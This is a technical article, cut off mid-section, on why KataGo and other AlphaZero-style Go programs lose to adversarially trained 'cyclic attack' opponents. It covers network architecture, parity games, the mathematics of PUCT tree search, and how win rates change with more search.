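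The new adversary fills the board more densely than the original and tends to build small groups inside the ring. In a sample game on the page *Vision transformer*, it starts its inner group in the centre at move 17, and the transformer closes a ring around it at move 248. The transformer captures the inner group at move 255, but the adversary plays back into the empty space and builds another. The ring is lost by move 283, and the adversary captures it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that the program would have to detect the danger early to save its ring.

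### Does convolution still contribute?

The transformer's losses show that convolution isn't necessary for this weakness. Tseng and colleagues also conclude that convolution is not the cause, but it could still be the cause in convolutional networks if transformers make the same mistake for a different reason. A transformer can attend to any part of the board, but it can also learn to pass totals between neighbouring patches, and self-play would reward that method just as it does in a convolutional network. Wu's description of the faulty count could then be right even though convolution isn't needed to produce it.

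The transformer may also have been too shallow for the whole-board analysis that rings require. To check this, Tseng and colleagues looked at smaller boards, where such analysis should be easier. The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, and even with 512 visits it badly misjudged a ring the researchers built on an 11×11 board. The 2022 KataGo network also loses to its adversary on boards as small as 12×12, so a smaller board does not seem to give the transformer any special advantage. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers would not help, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would.

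For a direct comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network under similar conditions. It became about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, though it had only a fifth as many parameters. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so its attack does not depend on anything peculiar to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so the researchers suggest that transformers may be "marginally more robust" at a given strength.

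A 5×5 convolution window moves information two points per layer instead of one, but Gleave reported that the team had trained networks with larger windows and seen no improvement. He did not regard this as decisive, because such a network might still use local methods even if they were less necessary. The networks had also trained on games from earlier KataGo networks, and those games would have contained very few dangerous rings.

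*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a network that repeats a pattern of two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block. Compared with a convolutional network, ResTNet reduced the average probability of a successful attack by the cyclic adversary from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent, and the mean squared error on ring positions from 2.58 to 1.07.

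An error of 1.07 is still large. If the estimates run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as in AlphaZero, a network that rated every position even would have an error of 1. ResTNet lacked the convolutional network's strong confidence in the wrong result, but on average its estimates for ring positions were no more accurate than rating them all even.

The improvement suggests that the network's design affects how badly it misjudges rings. But it may overstate how much ResTNet's design protects it, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to ResTNet. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, but lost most of its games once the adversary had trained against it. According to Tseng and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the ResTNet work, its networks learned from games by people and convolutional programs, so the results may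 not carry over to self-play.

A network's design and its training could also reinforce each other. Another participant in the discussion with Wu imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. Training against an attacker might teach it to avoid rings in the top left corner, but the attacker would then build them in the top right, and the network might forget its first lesson while learning the second. It could never simply avoid all rings, because a player who did that would lose too many ordinary games. (The experiments with networks retrained on rings bear on this prediction.)

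### Ladders and other long-distance patterns

Go programs had trouble with long-distance patterns before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. In a ladder, the defender flees diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, with neither player having a real choice of moves. The defender's group escapes if it reaches a friendly stone, which usually leaves the attacker's position badly damaged, and is captured if it reaches the edge or an enemy stone. A single stone in the far corner can therefore determine the outcome when the ladder has barely begun.

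Wang and colleagues report, based on conversations with Wu, that many Go programs misjudge ladders. The problem is worst early in training and with little search, but it also occurs with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids it by giving its network precomputed information about ladders. A fix like this requires a developer who already knows about the weakness and can write a program that solves it.

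Ladders are among the first tactics beginners learn, so they should appear in training far more often than dangerous rings. Networks still have trouble with ladders, which suggests that rarity is not the only obstacle and that these networks have difficulty learning long-distance patterns. ResTNet's results support this. The convolutional network predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 59.15 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing if captures and escapes are equally common, while ResTNet was correct 80.01 per cent of the time.

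Programs have also overlooked captures that were only one or two moves away. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would have judged correctly. KataGo's inputs for groups with up to three liberties reduce this problem. Earlier in its training, the cyclic adversary also beat KataGo by attacking huge groups, most of which weren't rings. The network therefore seems to have trouble counting the liberties of large groups even when they don't form a ring.

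### Parity in Nim and Chomp

In some simple games, the result depends on a property that can't be seen in any one part of the board. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies *impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available*. Its main example is Nim, where players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins.

To find the winner, write the size of each heap as a binary number and count the ones in every column. If all the counts are even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, every count is even:

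| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So the player to move loses. If the last heap had 7 objects instead of 6, the right-hand column would contain three ones, and the player to move could win by removing one object from that heap.

The *parity* of a count is whether it is odd or even. If a network has examined every digit in a column except one, and that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the parity is still equally likely to be odd or even. Taking more of the heaps into account therefore doesn't gradually improve the network's estimates, so training has no series of small improvements to follow. Zhou and Riis also cite evidence that a modest rate of wrong answers in the training data can reduce a network to guessing, even for fairly short strings of digits. They found that AlphaZero-style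 programs had significant difficulty learning Nim, particularly on larger boards.

Self-play gives the network a wrong answer to learn from whenever a player wins from a position that should be lost. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* measured how often this happened when the trained programs played against themselves. In ordinary AlphaZero's Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of 814 theoretically lost positions, or 14 per cent. On the two rectangular Chomp boards in the study, the rates were 3 and 4 per cent.

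Chomp, like Nim, is an impartial game, and AlphaZero's play in it depended on the shape of the board. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero chose a winning move whenever it had one. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, its first move was a mistake in all 60 games. Square boards have a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. Non-square boards lack this symmetry, and their winning strategies are hard to describe. AlphaZero may have learned a rule that works on square boards and has no equivalent on the others, much as Wu thinks KataGo's count works for every group that doesn't form a loop.

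Kong and colleagues also tried giving the network the three most recent positions instead of only the current one. Earlier work had proposed this for Nim, where comparing successive positions shows how the heaps have changed. It did not help in Chomp, where the share of correct moves fell from 61 to 48 per cent on the 9×10 board and stayed at about 46 per cent on the 10×11 board. The network that trained on a solver's moves and played perfect games on the larger board was also convolutional, so convolution did not prevent it from learning the right moves when the training data contained them.

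Nim is only a partial analogy for rings. In Nim, seeing some of the heaps gives no hint of the result, so a network that fails to learn parity can only guess. Seeing part of a ring gives a misleading hint, because each stretch looks like an ordinary well-connected group with support on both sides. A misleading hint fits KataGo's behaviour in the cyclic attack better than guessing does, because KataGo confidently gives itself a 99 per cent chance of winning.

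## Why can tree search fail to correct a confident error?

KataGo can recover from a wrong value-head estimate because, in ordinary play, its search corrects many of the network's mistakes. But against the cyclic attack, the search often detects the danger too late. To detect it in time, the search would have to reach positions in which the opponent captures the ring, and those few results would have to outweigh thousands of estimates that the ring is safe. Both conditions depend on the search's rule for allocating visits.

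### How the search divides its visits

At every position on the way down the tree, KataGo compares the candidate moves and follows the one with the highest score. Wu gives the score as

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the position after a candidate move, $P(c)$ is the move's prior, and $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$ so far. The sum runs over all candidate moves $c'$, so it gives their total visits. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, which KataGo sets to 1.1, controls how much the search explores.

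The first term, $V(c)$, is an average over the part of the tree that begins at $c$:

$$V(c) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x \in T_c} \hat v(x)$$

$T_c$ is the set of positions in that part of the tree, including $c$ itself, and $|T_c|$ is the number of positions in it. $\hat v(x)$ is the network's estimate of the value of position $x$, or the actual result if the game is over. A finished game counts again each time a visit reaches it. All values are from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move, so a position that is good for KataGo counts as bad on the opponent's turns.

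The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. A move's bonus grows slowly as the search visits other moves and shrinks when the search visits that move. The bonus is multiplied by the prior, so a move with a prior of 1 per cent gets a fiftieth of the bonus of a move with a prior of 50 per cent and the same number of visits.

If all the moves in a position look equally good, they have the same $V$ and differ only in the bonus. The search then always follows the move with the largest $P(c)/(1+N(c))$, which keeps these ratios nearly equal, so the visits end up roughly proportional to the priors, as Wu notes. For example, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 1,000 visits split into about 600, 300 and 100.

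A difference in value can reduce a move's share much further. Suppose the opponent has two moves, a normal one with a prior of 0.95 and a strange one with a prior of 0.05, and the strange one looks worse by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. Out of 10,000 visits, the formula gives the strange move about 17, compared with 500 if the two looked equal. Out of a million visits, it gives the strange move about 180, so a hundred times as much search examines the move only about ten times as often.

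Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe this behaviour more generally. They show that the shares of visits approximate the probabilities $y$ that solve

$$\max_{y}\ \Big[\sum_a q_a\,y_a - \lambda_N \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{y_a}\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

where $q_a$ is the average value the search has found for move $a$, $p_a$ is its prior, $N$ is the total number of visits, $|A|$ is the number of possible moves, and $c$ is the exploration constant. The first sum rewards moves with high values, and the second penalises departures from the priors. The weight of the penalty, $\lambda_N$, shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. Search therefore does free itself from the priors, but slowly, and what replaces them is an average of the value head's estimates.

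### How long a refutation can stay hidden

A *refutation* is a sequence of moves that proves another move is a mistake. Suppose KataGo is evaluating a move that would lose its ring, and the shortest refutation is eight moves long, with four moves by the opponent and four replies by KataGo. This length is realistic. When KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary at 10 million visits per move, Wang and colleagues found an average of 8.4 moves between its last chance to win and the capture.

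As a simplification, assume that all moves look equally good in every position on the way, so that visits follow the priors exactly. If each of the opponent's moves has a prior of 0.05 and each reply has a prior of 0.5, the share of visits that follow the whole sequence is

$$0.05^4 \times 0.5^4 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

The search should therefore first reach the end of the sequence after about 2.6 million visits to the losing move. This number depends heavily on the priors of the opponent's moves. It would fall to about 160,000 with priors of 0.1 and rise to 100 million with priors of 0.02.

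A real search can be faster or slower than this. The opponent can often fill a ring's liberties in any order, and if all 24 orders of the four moves worked, the search would reach one of the captures after about 107,000 visits. It would also be faster if a position partway through the sequence already looked bad for KataGo, and slower if the value head rated the opponent's moves as mistakes.

KataGo also penalizes moves it has not tried. An untried move has no average value of its own, so KataGo gives it the value of the current position minus $0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{explored}}}$, where $P_{\text{explored}}$ is the total prior of the moves already tried. If a position has two moves of equal value, with priors of 0.95 and 0.05, the second gets its first visit after 42 visits to the first, compared with 18 without the penalty. The penalty matters mainly near the end of the sequence, since earlier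 positions have had plenty of visits by then.

The assumption of equal values is probably more realistic in the cyclic attack than in most positions. If KataGo's value head estimates its winning chance at above 99 per cent after nearly every move, the values differ too little to guide the search much. The search then selects moves to examine mostly by their priors, which come from a policy head trained on games in which such attacks hardly ever occurred.

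### What happens after the search finds the refutation

Since $V(c)$ is an average, it still includes the old estimates after the search finds that a move loses. This is a much smaller obstacle than finding the refutation.

Suppose a move has had 10,000 visits with an average winning chance of 0.99, and the best alternative stands at 0.95. From now on, every visit to the first move follows the refutation and returns 0. After $k$ such visits, the average is

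$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.99}{10{,}000 + k}$$

which falls below 0.95 when $k$ reaches 422. That is about a six-thousandth of the 2.6 million visits needed to find the refutation in the previous example.

The true number would be somewhat higher, because the first visit to reach the capture does not make all later visits follow it. The averages along the way must first change enough that the search selects the refuting move on each of the opponent's turns and finds no better reply on KataGo's. Positions deep in the tree have few visits, so their averages change quickly, and the lower evaluation of KataGo's position then moves up towards the root.

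The program's final choice adds a longer delay. Wang and colleagues describe it as a random draw in which a move's chance is proportional to

$$N(c)^{1/\tau}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how random the choice of move is. At $\tau = 1$, the program plays each move with probability equal to its share of the visits. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. A move's average value affects this choice only indirectly, by influencing how many visits the move gets during the search.

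If the alternative in the example has had 500 visits when the losing move's average drops below 0.95, the losing move still has 10,422. A program that stopped searching then would play the losing move with 95 per cent probability at $\tau = 1$, and almost certainly at lower temperatures. The alternative would need more than 9,900 further visits to become the most visited move, which is far more than 422 but still few compared with the number used in the search for the refutation.

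Grill and colleagues criticise visit counts because a newly discovered good position may need many more visits before the counts reflect it. They propose choosing moves from the solution of their formula instead, which changes as soon as the averages do. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also notes that the two methods agree only as the number of visits approaches infinity. Using the formula's solution could make KataGo abandon a losing move sooner once that move's average had dropped, but it would not help before the search had reached the capture.

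### Why thousands of estimates can share one error

Averaging many estimates normally makes the result more reliable because some are too high and others too low. This works only if the errors are at least partly independent. If each of $n$ estimates has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

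If each estimate has a typical error of $\sigma = 0.2$ and the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 estimates has a typical error of only 0.002. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is 0.18, almost as large as that of a single estimate, because more visits cannot remove the error that all the estimates share.

KataGo uses the same network to evaluate every position in its search tree. In the cyclic attack, that network misjudges a large ring because of its closed shape. If the search starts from a position with such a ring, moves elsewhere on the board leave the shape unchanged, so the ring is still there in nearly every position the search reaches, and the network makes the same mistake in those positions.

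The network's error persists until the ring of stones is captured. After that, the network is evaluating an ordinary position in which KataGo has lost a large part of the board. To reach that position, the search has to continue through a series of earlier ones that all seem to be winning for KataGo. With a typical mistake in a local fight, a few more moves often produce a familiar shape and a better estimate.

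Delaying moves can also hide a capture from the search. Wang and colleagues observed that KataGo often has moves that postpone a conflict without settling it, typically a strong threat that the opponent has to answer. Each threat and answer pushes the capture two moves deeper into the tree. If the capture then lies beyond the positions the search has examined, the line ends in another estimate that treats the ring as safe, and the useless threat looks like a successful defence. Game programmers call this the *horizon effect*. To overcome it, the search has to follow the refutation separately after each delaying move.

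Search can correct the error behind the pass attack much more easily, because two passes end the game and put an actual result in the tree. With a ring, search may have to look many moves ahead before it finds anything that contradicts the value head's estimate.

### KataGo's confidence during a game

This account fits KataGo's behaviour against the cyclic adversary, where its estimate stays above 99 per cent and often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy between KataGo's predictions and the final results at 4,096 visits per move. In games the adversary won, the cross-entropy was higher than in normal self-play games for most of the game, and came close to their level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The two findings are compatible because a game can continue long after the ring is captured.

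A search with 4,096 visits can miss a capture only three moves away. Suppose that the opponent needs one more preparatory move and can then capture whatever KataGo does, and that the policy head gives each of the opponent's two moves a prior of 0.02. Under the equal-value simplification, only one visit in 2,500 would reach the capture, so the search would find it once or twice among thousands of positions in which the ring still seemed safe. After the opponent had played the preparatory move, about one visit in 50 would reach the capture, and the search would quickly give it more visits. These priors are invented, but the example shows how KataGo's estimate could collapse so suddenly.

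In the cyclic attack, KataGo's last chance to save the ring usually comes several moves before the capture. By the time the search correctly lowers KataGo's estimate, the ring can no longer be saved.

### Unlimited search and the worst case

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly. The bonus in the PUCT formula keeps growing for a move while the search isn't visiting it, so every move with a prior above zero eventually gets another visit. Superko prevents endless games, so the search would eventually reach finished games and fill the tree with actual results. The influence of the priors and early estimates would fade, and in each position nearly all visits would go to the best moves.

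The mathematical guarantees began with UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no priors. In place of KataGo's bonus it uses

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(c)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the current position and $C$ is a constant. Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, proved that it finds the best move in the limit. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes the PUCT bonus as a heuristic departure from the rule behind UCT, for which the work of Grill and colleagues supplied a justification afterwards.

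A guarantee in the limit does not bound how long the search will take. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree in which UCT takes an extremely long time to find the best result. At each of $D$ steps, the player can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of $(D-1)/D$, stopping at the second gives $(D-2)/D$, and so on down to 0. Only continuing at every step gives the full reward of 1. With $D = 20$, stopping at the first step gives 0.95 and stopping at the second gives 0.90, so every reward found before the best one makes continuing look worse.

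Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They give both options a prior of one half. For the search to keep continuing, its bonus has to make up for a loss of at least $1/D$ at every step. If $m_d$ is the number of visits to the position after $d$ decisions to continue, counted when the search first reaches the full reward, this implies

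$$m_{d-1} \geq \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is half of $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$. With $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, a position that needs 10,000 visits requires at least 62,500 visits to the position before it. That one requires about 2.4 million visits to its own predecessor, and the next requires 3.7 billion. For the whole chain of 20 steps, the paper's general formula gives a minimum of $2^{256}$ visits, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper prints $2^{2048}$ for this example, which is more than its formula supports, but both numbers are hopelessly large.) A search that simply went through the entire tree would need about a million steps.

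Much shorter chains already cause problems in practice. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) reports that UCT began to have trouble with this kind of tree at a depth of ten.

Coquelin and Munos call UCT too "optimistic" because its exploration bonus is too small to be safe. The bonus comes from a theory that assumes random samples from the same distribution. In a tree, early visits to a branch are worse than such samples because the search has not yet learned how to play well there, and the bonus does not allow for this. They designed a safer version with a larger bonus near the root, but it visits both options almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so it loses much of the selectivity that makes the method useful.

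This tree is an extreme case designed to defeat the algorithm, with a single player and one good path. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, argue that a win cannot be this hard to find in a two-player game, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every reply and therefore leads to a huge number of winning endings. But Coquelin and Munos regard the extension to two players as straightforward. The part of the result relevant to KataGo is that AlphaZero's search can be extremely slow when the path to the right answer passes through positions that look bad, even if the results at the end of each line are exact.

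### Traps and harmful lookahead

Chess provides more natural examples. In 2010, Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied *shallow traps*, positions in which the opponent has a short forced win. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, the three researchers argued that UCT tends to misjudge such positions.

Tree search can fail to correct a confident error partly because it averages the values of the replies it examines. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move, of which 29 are harmless and one wins. The move loses against correct play, so its true winning chance is 0. If the search has visited each reply equally often and valued the harmless ones at 1 and the winning one at 0, its average is 29/30, or about 97 per cent. The average falls only as the search concentrates on the winning reply. If the win takes several moves to appear, the search may first have to find the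 right reply in several such positions.

The cyclic attack is a trap of this kind, but it is harder for the search to detect. The short traps in chess lead quickly to checkmate or a loss of pieces. In the cyclic attack, the result becomes clear only when the ring is captured, and until then the value head's evaluations give the search no sign of danger.

More search can even make decisions worse, a problem called *lookahead pathology*. Researchers first found it in the 1980s in programs that search every line to a fixed depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT has the same problem, using artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. Whenever the player to move has a win, one randomly chosen move keeps it. Each other move loses the win with probability $\gamma$, which they call the *critical rate*. At $\gamma = 0$ no move is a mistake, and at $\gamma = 1$ only one move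 in each winning position keeps the win.

The table shows what goes wrong in a small case with $\gamma = 1$ and two moves per position. It compares starting positions that are won for the player to move with ones that are lost. For each, it gives the average share of later positions that are wins for that same player after different numbers of moves, calculated from the model.

| Moves ahead | Starting from a win | Starting from a loss |
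|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 66.4% |

Both columns approach two thirds. If a search spread its visits evenly and averaged the results, wins and losses would become harder to distinguish as it went deeper, even with a perfect evaluation of each position. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT behaves this way when $\gamma = 1$ and its exploration constant is large enough.

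In their experiments, the effect also appeared with much smaller constants. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games of at most 50 moves and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They drew the evaluations from those of the chess program Stockfish to imitate a realistic value estimate. At $\gamma = 1$, more search led to worse decisions in every setting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it almost disappeared.

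They also used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, and about 40 to 50 per cent of the sampled positions had a rate above 0.9. But real games differ from the model in other ways, such as neighbouring positions tending to have similar values. Earlier work found harmful lookahead only in particular chess endings and variants of other games.

Lookahead pathology is unlikely to explain the cyclic attack, because KataGo's search concentrates on promising moves instead of spreading out evenly, and the adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more. But the experiments show that averaging can hide a decisive difference between two moves when the search doesn't concentrate on the best replies. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's search misses those replies because the network gives it the wrong priors and values.

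### How search errors return to training

The policy head learns to imitate the search, so when the search misses a refutation, the policy head learns to give the refuting moves low probability.

When every move has the same estimated value, visits are proportional to the priors, so the policy head's training target is roughly the same as its current output. A refuting move with a prior of 1 per cent gets about 1 per cent of the visits, and training leaves its prior at about 1 per cent. Wu considers this property useful in general because informal tests suggested that it helps the policy head settle. But it also means that the policy head improves only where the search finds a difference in value, and the search finds no difference when the value head rates every line as equally safe.

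The number of visits also limits the search. KataGo's full training searches use at most 1,000 visits, and Wu notes that a search with too few visits usually stays close to the priors. A move with a prior well below 0.1 per cent often gets no visits. Grill and colleagues point out that the training target can improve a move's probability only if the search has tried the move at least once.

KataGo has a partial remedy. To keep the search from dropping a good move from the random noise too early, it guarantees every move that has received a visit at the root a minimum number of visits:

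$$n_{\text{forced}}(c) = \sqrt{2\,P(c)\sum_{c'} N(c')}$$

Here $P(c)$ includes the noise. In a search with 1,000 visits, a move with a prior of 0.05 gets at least ten visits. Most such moves are bad, so KataGo afterwards subtracts forced visits that would not have happened under the normal formula, and removes moves left with only one visit. Without this step, the policy head would learn to play the bad moves.

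Ten visits can reveal a tactic that works within two or three moves, but they are very unlikely to reveal an eight-move refutation if the value head rates KataGo's position favorably at every step. The guaranteed visits, like the noise, apply only at the root. If they don't make the refuting moves look better, pruning removes the extra visits from the training target, and the policy head learns nothing from them.

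The game results don't correct the value head either, because neither side has found the refutation and so neither plays it. Here the lookahead repeats the error instead of improving each head as intended.

### Would a search of every move do better?

*Alpha-beta search*, the traditional method in chess programs, in its basic form considers every legal move to a fixed depth, so it does not depend on priors to decide which moves to examine. It takes the highest value among the moves on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, rather than averaging them, so a single winning reply is enough to reject a move. In the trap with 30 replies, it would give the move a value of 0 as soon as it had examined the winning reply.

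Alpha-beta saves time by skipping moves that cannot change the result. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, alpha-beta does not examine the other replies. With $b$ moves in every position and an even depth of $d$, a search of every line evaluates $b^d$ final positions. Alpha-beta evaluates only $2b^{d/2}-1$ if it always tries the best move first. The table uses typical values of 35 moves for chess and 250 for Go.

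| Depth in moves | Chess, every line | Chess, alpha-beta at best | Go, every line | Go, alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,400 | 3.9 billion | 125,000 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 86,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 31 million |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10¹² | 3 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.8 billion |

In chess, alpha-beta could settle every line of eight moves with about 3 million evaluations, close to the 2.6 million visits the simplified MCTS needed to first reach one particular refutation. This is why chess traps are less of a problem for alpha-beta. In Go, the same depth would take 7.8 billion evaluations, about 3,000 times that MCTS's total. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 10 million visits take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, 7.8 billion evaluations would take more than a month for a single move.

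Even this estimate assumes that alpha-beta always tries the best move first. A Go program would probably order moves with its policy head, which ranks the refutation of a ring very low. Alpha-beta would still reach the refutation, but only after examining many worse moves, so it would prune much less in the positions where pruning was needed.

A complete search also has a horizon. If it stops after eight moves and the capture comes on the tenth, the value head still rates the ring as safe at the end of the line. Because alpha-beta takes the highest or lowest value, one badly wrong estimate can determine its move, whereas MCTS would average that estimate with many others. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found harmful lookahead with alpha-beta in their artificial games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

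Alpha-beta search doesn't always win either, even when the amount of computation is manageable. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman report in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that UCT consistently beat minimax, the method on which alpha-beta is based, when neither had game-specific knowledge. In Go, a full search near the root could be a practical safeguard against refutations of three or four moves, since searching to a depth of four needs as few as 125,000 evaluations. But the cyclic adversary's traps against a high-visit KataGo are usually about twice as deep.

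## How much does extra search help against the attacks?

KataGo loses less often to the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but the improvement is slow. The adversary won 97 per cent of games at one search setting, and it still wins most games when KataGo searches about 2,400 times as much, at ten million visits per move. Some of the other attacks stop working once KataGo uses a few visits, or a few dozen, per move.

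### Win rates up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues ran the finished cyclic adversary against the original 2022 KataGo network at several levels of search. The adversary used 600 visits per move. The confidence intervals in the table are based on the number of games at each level.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
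| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The drop between 4,096 and one million visits is too large to be chance, but the drop between one million and ten million could be, since both figures rest on only 50 games and the intervals overlap heavily. An appendix to the paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7 per cent, which is also within the interval. When the attack works at ten million visits, KataGo still loses a very large group. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, the adversary wins these games by 89.5 to 167.5 points.

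Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo makes at least 150 moves in each of the sample games, so a single game would take about a week. ELF OpenGo beat top professionals with 80,000 visits per move, less than a hundredth as many.

Wang and colleagues split KataGo's search across parallel threads to finish their games in a reasonable time, using 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. For a fixed number of visits, more threads usually make the search weaker, because each thread has to choose a path before the others have returned their results. KataGo might therefore play somewhat better if it made the ten million visits one at a time, but each move would take too long for most people.

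### What a doubling of search buys

Tseng and colleagues propose a way to judge whether such an improvement is fast or slow. They define a program's *inference-compute robustness* against an opponent as the rate at which its win rate rises with more computation per move. As a baseline, they let the program play a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If the program needs much more search to beat an adversary than to beat the copy, it lacks this robustness.

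They applied the test to networks that had trained on the exploits and to the vision transformer, and none of these programs was strongly robust against its strongest adversary. A rough version of the test is also possible for the original KataGo. The Elo formula converts a win rate $p$ into a rating gap:

$$\Delta = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Doubling KataGo's search helps it less than a third as much against the cyclic adversary as against normal opponents. The adversary wins 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo uses 4,096 visits and 72 per cent when it uses ten million, which correspond to Elo gaps of 623 and 164 points. KataGo therefore gains 459 points from about 11 doublings, or 41 points per doubling. Wang and colleagues estimate that, in ordinary play, an earlier KataGo network gains about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or 148 points per doubling.

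The ratings here are only a scale for win rates, since the adversary has no meaningful general rating. The comparison also involves two different networks, and the estimate for ordinary play is an extrapolation. But the gap is too wide for the small samples to explain. The confidence interval at ten million visits corresponds to gains from about 30 to 50 points per doubling.

If the trend continued, KataGo would have to double its search four more times, to about 160 million visits per move, to win half its games against this adversary, which loses to beginners. Each move would then take at least 16 hours.

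### Better judgement or a worse attack?

A falling win rate doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues name three other factors that could contribute:

- The adversary predicts KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy head alone. The more KataGo searches, the more often it plays something else, and the worse the adversary's predictions become.
- The adversary trained against KataGo with at most 131,072 visits. With ten million, KataGo searches 76 times as much and may behave in ways that the adversary never met in training.
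- KataGo might form fewer rings when it searches more, without being any better at recognising when a ring is in danger.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that poor predictions of KataGo's replies weaken the attack. They tested an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, and its win rate fell as KataGo searched more. The same adversary won all its games when it used the recursive search, which runs KataGo's full search to predict each reply.

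Recursive search takes too much compute to use in full against a million-visit KataGo, so Pelrine tested it on single positions. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games he examined at that visit count. In five of the nine, it had already trapped a ring and could have won with correct play, but it made a mistake that let the ring escape. Pelrine took the last winning position from each of these five games and had the adversary choose its move again, varying how much of KataGo's search it simulated.

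| Simulated visits for KataGo | Positions in which the adversary found a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 (policy head only) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

If the adversary had won all five of these games, its record would have been 46 wins out of 50, or 92 per cent. Much of KataGo's apparent improvement at a million visits may therefore come from the adversary's crude model of its opponent. A better model need not take much computation. Simulating 100 visits for KataGo adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, compared with the million KataGo uses.

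Wang and colleagues saw a similar trend in full games. They played a weaker version of the adversary against KataGo with 8,192 visits, in sets of 48 games. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with the amount of simulated search, though not at every step. The win rates at high visit counts are thus lower bounds on how often an attacker could beat KataGo, and the true rates may be much higher.

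### A second look at the losing moves

To measure KataGo's judgement separately from the adversary's, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each, he found the last position where KataGo could still have won if both sides played perfectly from there. KataGo then searched each position again with up to 500,000 visits, and the researchers recorded its top-ranked move.

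This design avoids the problems with win rates. The ring is already on the board, so KataGo can't do better by avoiding rings, and the adversary's predictions no longer matter. Pelrine chose positions with fairly clear winning and losing moves, because in many others KataGo can play a threat that postpones the decision. When KataGo still preferred such a threat, the researchers counted the result as inconclusive.

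They repeated the test on six positions with short traps, in which the adversary could capture the ring three moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. The table gives the results for both sets.

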